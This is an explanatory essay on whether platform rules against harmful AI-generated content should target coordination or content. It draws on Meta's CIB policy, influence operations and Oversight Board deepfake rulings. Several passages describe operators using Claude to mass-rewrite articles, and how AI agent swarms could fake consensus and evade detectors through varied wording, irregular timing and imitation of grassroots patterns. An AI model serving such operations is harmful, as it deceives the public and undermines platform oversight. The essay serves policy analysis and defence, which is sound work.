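# Should Rules on Harmful AI-Generated Content Target Coordination or Content?

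## What the choice between coordination and content means

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Material that AI made or substantially altered is called synthetic media. Some of it is harmful, such as fake nude pictures, invented war footage and political posts from fictitious citizens. Social media platforms and legislatures both write rules against such material. The rules differ in their test, the fact that decides whether a rule applies.

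A content rule applies to a post because of what it says or shows, or the harm this does. A ban on fake nudes of real people, for example, applies no matter who posts them. A coordination rule applies when accounts act together towards a shared end, and a platform can enforce it without deciding whether anything they posted was false. Other rules depend on the actor, meaning the person or organisation behind the post. Still others depend on AI origin alone, such as a duty to attach an AI label, which is a notice that AI made or altered the post.

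Since 2018 the large platforms have fought organised manipulation mainly by looking for coordination, an approach that took shape when convincing fakes were hard to make. Today a person acting alone can produce a deepfake, which is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Someone who makes or posts harmful content from their own account, without a plan shared with others, may break no rule about coordination. A content rule can cover such a person, but then somebody has to judge what people say, and will sometimes judge wrongly. Governments also face a legal difficulty, because US courts give the strictest review to content-based laws, which apply because of what speech says.

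### Actors, behaviour and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019), written to guide regulators and industry, divides online deception into three parts. Manipulative actors take part knowingly and hide their identity and intent. Deceptive behaviour covers techniques that make a few people look like many, from automated accounts to offices of paid commenters. Harmful content is the posts themselves, including health misinformation and deepfakes.

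A rule can test the actor, the behaviour or the content, and her paper has an example of each. Twitter applied an actor test in August 2019, when it stopped selling advertising to state-controlled media. An independent public broadcaster could still buy an advertisement that a state-controlled channel could not, even if the wording was the same. California's bot law applies a behaviour test. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or sway their vote, and a person who discloses the bot is not liable. Pinterest used a content test for health, banning false cures for terminal or chronic illnesses and anti-vaccination advice.

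Coordination is only one kind of behaviour. A single undisclosed bot can break the California law, whereas coordination takes at least two accounts.

The three parts often occur together, but outsiders may discover them years apart. On 11 September 2014, a group of seemingly unconnected Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes in St Mary Parish, Louisiana, supported by videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. It became clear only later that the accounts were working together to imitate a local panic, and the platforms and the US government took some years more to confirm that the actor was a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency (IRA). A content rule could have applied almost at once, whereas an actor rule would have had to wait for the attribution.

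François observed that the American public argued mostly about actors, the technology industry worked on behaviour, and governments focused on content. She thought governments did so because everyone can see content, while patterns of behaviour across many accounts are visible mainly to the platform that hosts them. She advised addressing all three. But the working group that published her paper, according to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, urged policy makers to concentrate on actors and behaviour and to avoid basing decisions on content, since much of what people call fake news may be protected speech. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* later added two letters to the scheme, for degree and effect, or roughly how far an operation spreads and what it does to its audience.

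### How Facebook arrived at coordination

The coordination test grew out of an influence operation, an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. During the 2016 US presidential election, the IRA ran false American personas on Facebook, Twitter and other services. François and douek (2021) recounted in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that the platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team in charge of stopping them.

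In April 2017, three members of Facebook's security team published the company's first full account of the problem, *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). The white paper defined "false amplifiers" as coordinated activity by inauthentic accounts with the intent of manipulating political discussion, a definition that already contained the later rule in outline.

Even so, Facebook applied an actor test when it removed more IRA Pages and accounts in April 2018. Alex Stamos, its chief security officer, said the company removed them solely because the IRA controlled them. That test requires knowing who is behind an account, and within four months Facebook had a case where it did not know. On 31 July 2018, *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) announced the removal of 32 Pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". More than 290,000 accounts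 had followed at least one of the Pages. The evidence pointed to the IRA but was not conclusive. A known IRA account had been an administrator of one of the Pages, but for only seven minutes. Stamos wrote in the same announcement that Facebook could enforce its policies without confidently identifying the people who broke them.

The case also shows why a content test would have worked poorly. The network's "Resisters" Page had created an event for a protest in Washington against a far-right rally, and the administrators of five legitimate Pages had agreed to co-host it. More than 600 users said they would attend. An invitation to a protest doesn't break any sensible content rule, and the five co-hosts were sincere, but the organiser's identity was false.

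Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) became Facebook's standard term. Other companies adopted the phrase, but not always the same test. Twitter suspended manipulative networks of many kinds, but its public archive of information operations included only those it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor.

In October 2019 Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what inauthentic campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political discourse if authentic audiences shared it. Facebook therefore acted on behaviour, "not based on who the actors behind it are or what they say". The operator's identity could still affect how severely Facebook responded, since the same statement promised the broadest enforcement measures where a campaign worked for a government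 or came from abroad.

### What Meta's rule covers now

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has rewritten the rule several times. Its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy begins with a broad category, inauthentic behaviour, which it defines as various kinds of elaborate deception carried out through "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals". Assets include accounts, Pages and Groups. The goal must be to deceive Meta or its users, or to evade enforcement of Meta's other rules.

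CIB is a narrower category, covering "particularly sophisticated" inauthentic behaviour in which false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Meta says it applies these standards regardless of content or ideology.

Because the policy covers an "individual or individuals," it can apply to someone acting alone. One person who runs forty fake accounts to pass for forty citizens falls within it, and Meta will call the operation CIB if it is sophisticated enough. A person who posts from one real account in their own name does not, whatever they post, because there is no network and the account is authentic. It is less clear whether the policy covers someone with a single fake account, since its rationale refers to a network but its list of prohibitions refers simply to inauthentic assets. "Coordinated" thus describes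 the accounts, not the people, and accounts can be coordinated even when one person runs them all. In March 2026, for example, X's head of product reported finding one man in Pakistan who managed 31 hacked accounts, all posting AI-made war videos, according to IANS's *X exposes Pakistan-based operator running 31 accounts to share AI-generated war videos*.

Coordination also differs from parallel behaviour, in which many people do the same thing at once without an agreement, as in a trend. Meta's policy covers coordination only when the assets are inauthentic.

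Meta's CIB policy is now less tied to politics and more focused on pretending to be someone else than the earlier versions in its change log. One of those versions defined CIB as the use of multiple assets "working in concert", with fake accounts central to the operation. A later one required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has since removed both phrases, along with an express ban on deceiving users about the popularity of content. The remaining language concerns deception about identity or origin.

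Two provisions of the same policy also use other tests. Foreign interference is CIB whose operators are in a different country from their audience, so it depends partly on who and where the actor is. Another clause bars governments that have blocked social media for a sustained period from using their official departments to deny an unlawful attack on another state, so it depends on both the speaker and the message. Elsewhere Meta openly uses different tests. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes enforcement against accounts, rather than content, as central to its work on terrorist groups, and the company has long had a content rule against intimate images shared without the subject's consent.

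### What generative AI changed

Running a network of fake personas used to require a staff. In 2017 the white paper reported that most false amplification on Facebook came from coordinated people rather than automated processes. Much of the activity required language skills and a basic knowledge of politics in the target country. An operator who wanted forty accounts with distinct voices had to hire people who could write in them, or accept that the accounts would repeat one another.

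Operations can now use AI models to vary their content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that used a single account on Claude, the company's AI model, to rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, which it published on roughly 70 fake news sites. More than 250 inauthentic accounts on X helped to promote them. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic traced the account to a French advertising agency, so more than one employee may have used it. The paper's cases from Russian state media are better evidence of what one worker can do, because individual staff members there used Claude to produce as much as would normally require a trained editorial team.

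The change extends to faces and voices. Every CIB network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI, which Meta considered a meaningful shift from a year before. One Russian network invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and staffed it with fictitious analysts, who had AI-made profile photographs, biographies and research papers and appeared in videos talking to the camera. Another network used 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts to target audiences in ten countries. It published unique AI-written articles under the names of fake journalists, and Meta linked it to "a Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria". Meta did not state that this person worked alone, but one person could now plausibly run an operation of this size.

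Cheaply produced content has not drawn a large audience. About 500 accounts followed one or more of the Instagram accounts in the Bulgarian case, and most of the articles from the French agency drew little visible engagement.

Someone with only one account can use AI tools to make a fake photograph, video or voice recording that would once have needed a skilled editor, but not to simulate a crowd. Rules on coordination were never meant to cover such a person.

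### Four cases

The four cases below are invented, but each closely resembles recent events. They differ in how many people take part, how many accounts they use, whether they are honest about who runs the accounts, and what the posts contain.

In case A, a man uses an AI tool to make a fake nude of a colleague and posts it from his own account. He has no accomplice and no second account. Some businesses offer tools for this purpose. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes "nudify" apps, which generate sexual images of people without their consent, and Meta has sued one firm behind such services.

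In case B, one operator runs 40 personas on a social network, and AI writes everything they post. The posts are mostly true news with a slant, so a fact-checker would find little to correct, but the 40 people do not exist. Facebook described a similar tactic before AI tools were good. Its account of information operations, quoted in USC (2021), included fake accounts that promote real stories to make a view or a candidate seem better supported than it is. More recently, a Russian-run network that Meta removed in 2026 had promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin representative.

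In case C, thousands of strangers post AI-made clips of an ongoing war, each hoping for views. They have no common plan or leader, but they have all noticed what is popular. This is parallel behaviour, and money often drives it. ThePrint's *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan* (2026) reported that X changed its rules for sharing revenue with creators in March 2026 after a flood of AI-made videos about the war in Iran. From the outside, strangers and networks can look similar. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined what it treated as a network of channels, some of them created in clusters, with signs of AI in the scripts, visuals and narration. Investigators would find no such network in case C, because nobody connects the accounts.

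In case D, 3,000 members of a political campaign post AI-drafted messages at an agreed hour. The members are real people who each support the cause, so every account represents a different person's opinion, whereas the 40 accounts in case B all represent one person's.

No platform can sort millions of accounts into such cases by hand, so platforms rely on detectors, which are programs that flag or rank suspicious accounts or posts. A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or posts that it wrongly flags. Its precision is the share of flagged accounts or posts that were flagged correctly. A detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. If innocent accounts outnumber guilty ones by a thousand to one, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% will flag about ten innocent accounts for every guilty one it could catch. Another measure, the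 AUC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random guilty account above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

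## The case for rules that target coordination

The case for coordination rules starts from Gleicher's 2019 point that most of what influence operations post would be acceptable from sincere users. A platform that checks posts one at a time will therefore find little to remove. In May 2021 Facebook reviewed the more than 150 networks it had uncovered since 2017 and concluded that content "isn't a reliable signal" of an influence operation, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). Some operations had built an audience by reusing real posts, and real people had unknowingly shared memes made by operations. A content rule strict enough to catch the operators would have caught those people too.

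### A false impression of agreement

Defenders of coordination rules argue that acceptable posts can still do harm by misleading readers about how many people are speaking. In case B, each of the 40 personas may post a fair comment about a new tax. A reader who sees all 40 comments comes away thinking the tax is unpopular, but a single operator runs the personas, and he either dislikes the tax or was paid to attack it. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) reports that covert campaigns often try to shape second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. A moderator could read all 40 comments and still miss the deception, because no single comment contains it.

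Agreement is good evidence only if people reach it separately. Suppose 41 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If one person controls all 41 accounts, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, but it will look just as convincing. Readers will then overestimate the strength of the evidence, even if every post is accurate.

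A platform can apply a behaviour test without ruling on truth, which makes its takedowns easier to defend across political lines. In 2026 X exposed a foreign network that included 200 accounts posting about electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-centre companies that profit at consumers' expense. Many Americans have the same complaints. A US official praised the takedown as a shift towards exposing propaganda. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, replied that Twitter and the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she used to work, had done this for years.

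Enforcement against coordination also reaches further than deleting individual posts. A moderator who deletes a post usually leaves the account in place, and its owner can write another. Under rules Gleicher set out in 2019, Facebook removed every account, Page and group directly involved in a domestic campaign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), including the authentic ones, and permanently barred organisations that existed mainly to run such campaigns. A single decision therefore prevented the network's future posts, but it also removed posts that nobody objected to. Meta now says that when operators have taken over or targeted a genuine community, it may remove the operators and let the community stay.

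There is little evidence that false crowds change minds. A study of the IRA's 2016 Twitter campaign found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Giglietto's survey of recent research, describes a 2026 study of the deceptive networks that Meta identified around the 2020 US election. The networks reached 37 million American Facebook users, but three of them accounted for about 80% of that reach. People who had seen the posts appeared to differ from others in their ability to tell true from false, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for their prior characteristics. However, these outcomes don't directly test the false-consensus argument, which predicts a change in what people think others believe. Someone could be badly wrong about that without changing their own opinion or vote.

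### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in Science in January 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. The article is a policy argument that draws on earlier studies. The authors did not build a swarm or measure its effect on an audience, and they describe the harms as conditional.

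They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. Agents are programs that can plan and act with little supervision. Those in a swarm pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, and can work across several platforms. A single adversary could run thousands of these agents. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to spot because they relied on repetition and rigid scripts.

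To fake a consensus, the swarm first maps a social network to identify its communities and their beliefs. It places personas in each community that write in the local slang and post at irregular hours. The personas then introduce the same conclusion in communities that normally disagree, and like one another's posts to make it look popular. The agents can also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that draw a response. Some of the agreement becomes genuine as real users start to repeat the claim, partly because so many unconnected people seem to have reached it.

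Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination that is statistically unlikely to have arisen by chance. In a hypothetical example, if two unrelated accounts had a 1 in 100 chance of sharing the same link in the same minute, they would have a one in ten billion chance of doing so on five given occasions. An investigator could conclude that the accounts were connected without reading the linked article. But the calculation fails if the accounts have a common influence. Two strangers who follow the same news page will often share the same story within minutes. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine movements also produce bursts of activity.

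Although they note that professional fact-checkers have proved remarkably accurate and consistent, they avoid judging individual posts because they are troubled by the authority it would take to decide what counts as misinformation for everyone. They think a platform can more legitimately insist that the participants in a debate be authentic and independent.

They do not expect detection to be foolproof. Varied wording and irregular posting already defeat detectors that look for copies, and attackers could train a swarm to imitate the statistical pattern of a real grassroots campaign. Detection would still make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be exposed. In a simulation described in Giglietto's survey, AI agents that knew only which other agents were on their team behaved almost as synchronously as agents that openly planned together. This suggests swarms may leave traces by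 default, although an operator who knew about them would try to train the swarm not to leave them.

Schroeder and colleagues argue against relying on platforms to act voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures on which advertising revenue depends. They propose continuous monitoring with public audits, enforced by shutting non-compliant platforms out of advertising markets or app stores. Companies would have to disclose promptly when they flag an account, so that its owner could contest a mistake. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that a government could use a badly designed mandate against platforms it disliked.

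### Where acceptable coordination ends

The case for targeting coordination assumes that a platform can tell improper coordination from the ordinary kind. The legal scholar evelyn douek doubted this in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), writing that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree".

Her best-known example involved Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa on 20 June 2020. After a grandmother in Iowa posted a video on TikTok, young people reserved seats they did not mean to use, hoping to inflate the expected attendance and spoil the campaign's data. They shared advice on getting spare phone numbers to register with fake details, and deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan. Many people found this funny. douek asked how they would have reacted if followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same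 to a Biden rally.

Facebook's head of security replied that the stunt would not have counted as CIB, since the teenagers had not used fake accounts or misled Facebook users. In another case, 14 large, supposedly independent Facebook Pages had promoted the conservative site the Daily Wire by publishing the same articles at the same time with the same text. He said the rule did not apply to them either, because the accounts weren't fake, although Facebook later admitted that the Pages had broken its rules on branded content. This case is a problem for the false-consensus argument because, if the Pages were not really independent, their readers took one promotional effort for 14 separate endorsements, which is the harm that is supposed to justify the rule.

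CNetS's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives in the 2020 US election* (2020) describes how, in September 2020, Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, was paying teenagers in Phoenix, Arizona, to post identical political messages on Facebook and Twitter. Some of them were minors. They mostly replied to news articles, alleging that Democrats were using postal ballots to steal the election and playing down the threat from covid-19, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *US Teens Are Being Paid to Spread Disinformation on Social Media*. Both platforms suspended some of the accounts. Facebook later said that a marketing firm had recruited the teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters.

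Shannon McGregor, who studies political communication at the University of North Carolina, said that campaigns routinely enlist supporters for coordinated work on social media. In WIRED's *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?* she called the line between this work and inauthentic coordination blurred, and said that platforms seemed to respond differently each time. The Phoenix teenagers closely resemble the campaign members in case D, who are also real people posting prepared messages, but the teenagers were paid and concealed the connection. Software that searches for identical text would flag both groups and could not detect the payment.

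A test can be useful even when what it measures comes in degrees. Drivers can obey a speed limit, for example, because the authorities post the number. douek similarly wanted platforms to say in advance how many accounts make a network and how much misrepresentation makes an account fake, though she accepted that manipulators would use the information to stay just within the limits. She also rejected any exemption for good causes, since people will never agree on which causes are good. Facebook conceded part of her point within months, when Gleicher (2020) wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* of grey areas around deceptive behaviour. Meta's current definition of CIB still relies on the phrase "particularly sophisticated" without attaching a number to it.

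Other critics would replace the concept. In *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "coordinated social media manipulation", which they define as the orchestrated activity of multiple accounts to make content more visible and deceive audiences. The definition does not require fake accounts. Giglietto reads them as objecting that Meta's term confuses a suspicious feature, inauthenticity, with the actual wrong, the intent to manipulate. The term also suits some platforms badly, because a false name proves nothing on a site where everyone uses a pseudonym.

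Their definition describes the Phoenix case better than Meta's does, but it would be harder to enforce. Detection software can show that accounts repeatedly share similar content at the same time, but this does not prove manipulative intent, as the Weizenbaum Institute, where several of the authors work, acknowledges. For instance, researchers have found coordinated link-sharing in support of the German party AfD but could not verify who was behind it. Fake accounts are a cruder sign of wrongdoing, but platforms can check for them.

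*Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* also models how somebody decides whether to commission a campaign. The expected payoff is the chance of success times its value, minus three terms. The first is the chance of failure times the resulting loss. The second is the chance of detection times the chance of punishment times the penalty, and the third is the expense of running the campaign. A coordination rule affects the second term. Generative AI greatly reduces the third, so campaigns with a poor chance of success become worth trying unless detection or penalties rise to compensate.

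Another complaint is that the concept of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" serves Meta's interests. Hurcombe's *The discursive function of Meta's Newsroom* (2025) examines 181 posts that the company published between January 2016 and February 2021. It treats the term as a floating signifier, loose enough to mean whatever suits its user. The posts focused on outsiders who deceive the platform, with little about verified, highly partisan accounts with large audiences or the part that Facebook Groups played in spreading claims of election fraud. The vocabulary has since entered the EU's 2022 code of practice on disinformation and a similar Australian code, so regulators may have adopted Meta's view of the problem along with its words. However, Hurcombe's evidence is about how Meta talks, and a rule could be sound even if the company's description of the problem is self-serving.

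Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, find that Meta has narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) over the years, so activity that once counted as CIB can now stay up. Meta dropped its ban on faking popularity, which addressed the false-consensus harm more directly than anything left in the policy. Meta reported removing only one CIB network that targeted the European Economic Area in the second half of 2025, while in the last quarter of that year it acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook worldwide. The narrower definition may not explain why Meta removed so few networks, since operators may also have become fewer or better at hiding.

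### Real accounts that cause harm together

An internal Facebook report concluded that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm", a gap that its public statements had left out. The report, which BuzzFeed News published in full in April 2021, examined Stop the Steal, the movement that denied Donald Trump's defeat in the 2020 US election. The movement grew quickly through Facebook groups in the weeks before the attack on the US Capitol. The report found that most of the groups' administrators were authentic. Individual posts and comments tended not to break any rule, so staff could act only when a whole group or Page passed a threshold for violations.

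The report's figures also show why such a policy is hard to write, because the growth of Stop the Steal groups looked only partly organised. Invitations accounted for 67% of the people who joined, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. But the other third joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people. Staff found it difficult to establish that hundreds of groups and Pages were coordinated, because ordinary users had taken up the slogan and promoted it themselves.

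On 16 September 2021 Facebook announced a policy against "coordinated social harm". *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) applied the term to networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break the platform's rules systematically and cause harm. The policy let Facebook act against the core accounts of such a network together, by reducing their reach or disabling them. The first target was a network of nearly 150 accounts, Pages and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against covid-19 restrictions. Facebook had repeatedly removed the network's posts for health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence.

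The policy closed a smaller gap than the internal report had described. It required repeated violations of content rules, and most Stop the Steal posts did not violate any. In effect, it was a content rule with a heavier penalty for people who broke it together. It also lost the main advantage of a coordination test, because someone still had to judge the posts before Facebook could call the network harmful.

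Its first use drew criticism. Reset, a British non-profit that had already been monitoring the accounts, found that Facebook had removed only a small portion of Querdenken content, according to an Associated Press report that The Herald carried in autumn 2021. Many of the deleted comments came from people arguing against the movement. A political scientist in Munich objected that Facebook was intervening in one of the biggest issues of an election only days away, and Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) argued that the removals had no legal basis beyond the company's own standards. But Cliff Lampe, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, thought targeting networks was smart because deleting offenders one by one had never kept up with them.

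According to SpaceDaily, David Agranovich, Facebook's director of threat disruption, told reporters that the company had to distinguish adversarial networks from people who "organically come together to organize for social change". He called the German removals a start, and Facebook planned to expand its policy on coordinated social harm. That policy is largely absent from Meta's later rules on networks. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022* (2023) announced the removal of three networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and mass reporting, in which accounts file abusive complaints together, rather than for coordinated social harm. The current policy on inauthentic behaviour does not mention coordinated social harm. Meta can still remove real users who break its content rules, whether or not they act together.

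### What defenders say about people acting alone

The main argument for coordination rules does not apply to someone who posts from a single account. One reply is that such a person reaches few people. When Gleicher introduced the 2021 policy, he wrote that a tightly organised network could do far more harm in total than any one of its posts or accounts. This offers limited reassurance, because the networks that Meta identified in 2020 owed most of their reach to outside accounts that reshared their posts, and strangers can reshare a lone person's fake just as easily.

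Defenders also answer that other rules already cover the lone offender. Gleicher noted that Facebook removed individual posts and accounts for incitement, bullying and harmful health misinformation whether or not a network was involved. This answer holds for the man in case A, whose fake nude breaks Meta's rule on intimate images and would harm the victim even if only the victim's colleagues saw it. But these rules are content rules, so anyone who gives this answer accepts that platforms must sometimes judge what a post says or shows.

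Case C is harder to dismiss. Each stranger may reach only a small audience, but thousands of them together can fill people's feeds with invented scenes of a war. An investigator will find no network to remove, and a platform that wants to act against the clips for being false has to decide what really happened.

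## The case for rules that target content

The fake nude in case A harms its victim whether one man posted it or a thousand accounts posted it together. A platform that acts only against networks leaves this victim without a remedy, because the victim can report only the picture. A content rule lets the platform act on the picture.

### Judging the harm, whatever the tool

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, extend this reasoning to everything that AI can produce. They argue that synthetic media threatens people in the same ways as other harmful material, though in far greater quantity, so platforms should improve and enforce the rules they already have. They reach this position by rejecting both a ban on synthetic media and special rules for it.

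Platforms could not enforce a ban on AI-generated content, because they cannot reliably tell which posts AI made, and people who mean harm will choose tools that leave no watermark. A ban would be wrong even with perfect detectors, since people use AI to express their own ideas and audiences have an interest in seeing the results. Fisher and colleagues accept that a large enough flood of harmful material could outweigh these interests, but they think it is too early to assume that it does.

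Fisher and colleagues argue against special rules for AI-generated content by comparing two identical posts. One person types that geologists at Berkeley recommend eating a small rock every day, and another copies the same sentence from a chatbot. If readers don't know where either sentence came from, they are equally likely to believe it and come to harm. A moderator who removes only the chatbot's version therefore treats two posts with the same effects differently. Likewise, a fake recording of a politician discussing electoral fraud can disrupt an election whether the forger used AI or hired an impressionist. X's policy at the time was to lean towards removing borderline posts that included misleading media, which Fisher and colleagues considered arbitrary. They thought YouTube's approach was easier to defend because it removed misinformation that posed a serious risk of egregious harm,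 however it was made.

AI-specific rules also tend to be too narrow. Meta's former policy on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying words they had not said. It did not cover a fake video of a politician stuffing a ballot box. Several platforms' rules also depend on whether a post misleads, but content can do harm without deceiving anyone. An intimate deepfake can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. An image of explosions in the shape of a Star of David can spread contempt for Jews even if no one mistakes it for a photograph. A platform would need an AI version of its whole rulebook to cover every such harm.

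A case from June 2026 fits this argument. Meta had left up a digitally created image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil, with a caption accusing Jewish people of blackmailing politicians. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, alerted the company to the post. Meta then removed it under its general rule on hateful conduct, according to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026). The existing rule was adequate, but Meta had misapplied it at first.

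Fisher and colleagues think rules should target wrongful harm, which speakers typically cause deliberately, recklessly or negligently. If platforms owe their users some respect for free speech, as many people believe, a platform that removes a post must explain why the user had a duty not to post it, as well as explaining the harm. Someone who rightly condemns a former president for trying to steal an election breaks no duty, even if the speech inspires an unstable listener to attack him, but someone who calls for the attack does break one.

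On this view, AI origin still matters as context. If listeners know that AI made the politician's recording, they may take it as satire, and little harm may remain to prevent. Telling viewers that an intimate deepfake is AI-made helps its subject much less. Automated accounts also have a weaker claim to stay up than people do, because bots have no speech rights and only the audience's interests count in favour of keeping them. Case B needs rules on undeclared bots, fake engagement and foreign interference. Fisher and colleagues regard such rules as a separate matter and accept that platforms may enforce them aggressively.

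### The Oversight Board's rulings in 2026

The Oversight Board has applied content rules in cases involving AI-generated fakes. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta. It also recommends policy changes, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but may reject. Under the standard the Board takes from human rights law, a restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be the least intrusive measure that would work.

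The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, published on 10 March 2026, concerned a video that appeared to show widespread destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. A user in the Philippines posted it on 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran. The user's Facebook page had about 161,000 followers and presented itself as a news outlet. Text over the video read "Live now", and the post received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. They did send it to outside fact-checkers, who had more material than they could handle and did not rate it.

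Meta defended leaving the video up without a label. The Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay, because Meta removes misinformation only when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. But the Board held that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label, which Meta reserves for realistic AI-made media that creates a particularly high risk of seriously deceiving the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the label. It does not reduce a post's distribution, but people who try to reshare the post may see a warning.

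Supporters of behaviour rules can also use this case. After the Oversight Board asked Meta about the accounts behind the page, Meta disabled three of them. One had misrepresented its owner's identity, another belonged to the owner of a disabled account, and the third had artificially inflated engagement. This removed the page and its video. Even if Meta had applied its content rule correctly, the video would have stayed up with a notice. The Board concluded that accurate enforcement of the behaviour rules could have prevented the harm, and it described the content measures as "prone to a high failure rate". However, none of the three grounds required Meta to find coordination, and Meta investigated the accounts only after a user had appealed about the video.

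The ruling closest to case A is the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, from 23 June 2026. In September 2025 an Instagram user had posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-made, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. One of the two users who reported it said that it impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account, but the user who posted the video kept making sexualised content from her image. No human at Meta reviewed the post until the Board raised it. Meta's specialists then restricted it to adults but left it up, saying they had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported it. Meta said the video would have broken its rules if she had.

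The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video under its existing rule on intimate images shared without consent. The rule applies when an image is non-commercial and comes from a private setting, the person is nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose, and there is some sign that the person did not consent. The Board found that AI impersonation is "non-consensual by default". It rejected a label because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the images, and it rejected an age limit because the video would keep circulating. The Board had warned in 2024, in *New Decision Addresses Meta's Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, that even a 48-hour wait for review can be harmful, and the 2025 video stayed up for about nine months.

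On 17 September 2026 the Board ruled on fakes of two women in public life, one of them a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. In November 2025 a Facebook user had posted an album with a short, apparently AI-made video in which the councillor seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence, according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The album also included an apparently genuine photograph that named her and several other women at a protest against the far right. The album and the video together had more than 5,000 views.

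The councillor and another person reported the video for bullying and harassment. No human at Meta saw either report or the appeals that followed, so the other person took the case to the Board. Meta then examined the video and found no violation. Its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery does not protect adult public figures, and Meta read the remark about rape as a claim about some refugees rather than all or most of them. It also declined to add a label because the video seemed intended to be funny and so was unlikely to create a high risk of serious deception.

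In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision and required the company to remove the video as hate speech. The majority found that the video accused refugees as a group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority disagreed because they thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions and that political speech deserves a higher threshold for removal.

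The Board also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. A majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority thought that label too restrictive and preferred the milder "AI Info" notice. Another minority would have removed the video as misinformation, because the harm was grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice. The Board found that the bullying rule did not require removal, because the councillor is an elected official.

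A content rule protects victims only from the harms its drafters thought to include. The councillor got the video taken down because of what it said about refugees, not because it harmed her. If the forged video had shown her confessing to taking bribes, she might have suffered just as much, but the majority's reasoning on misinformation suggests that it would only have received a label.

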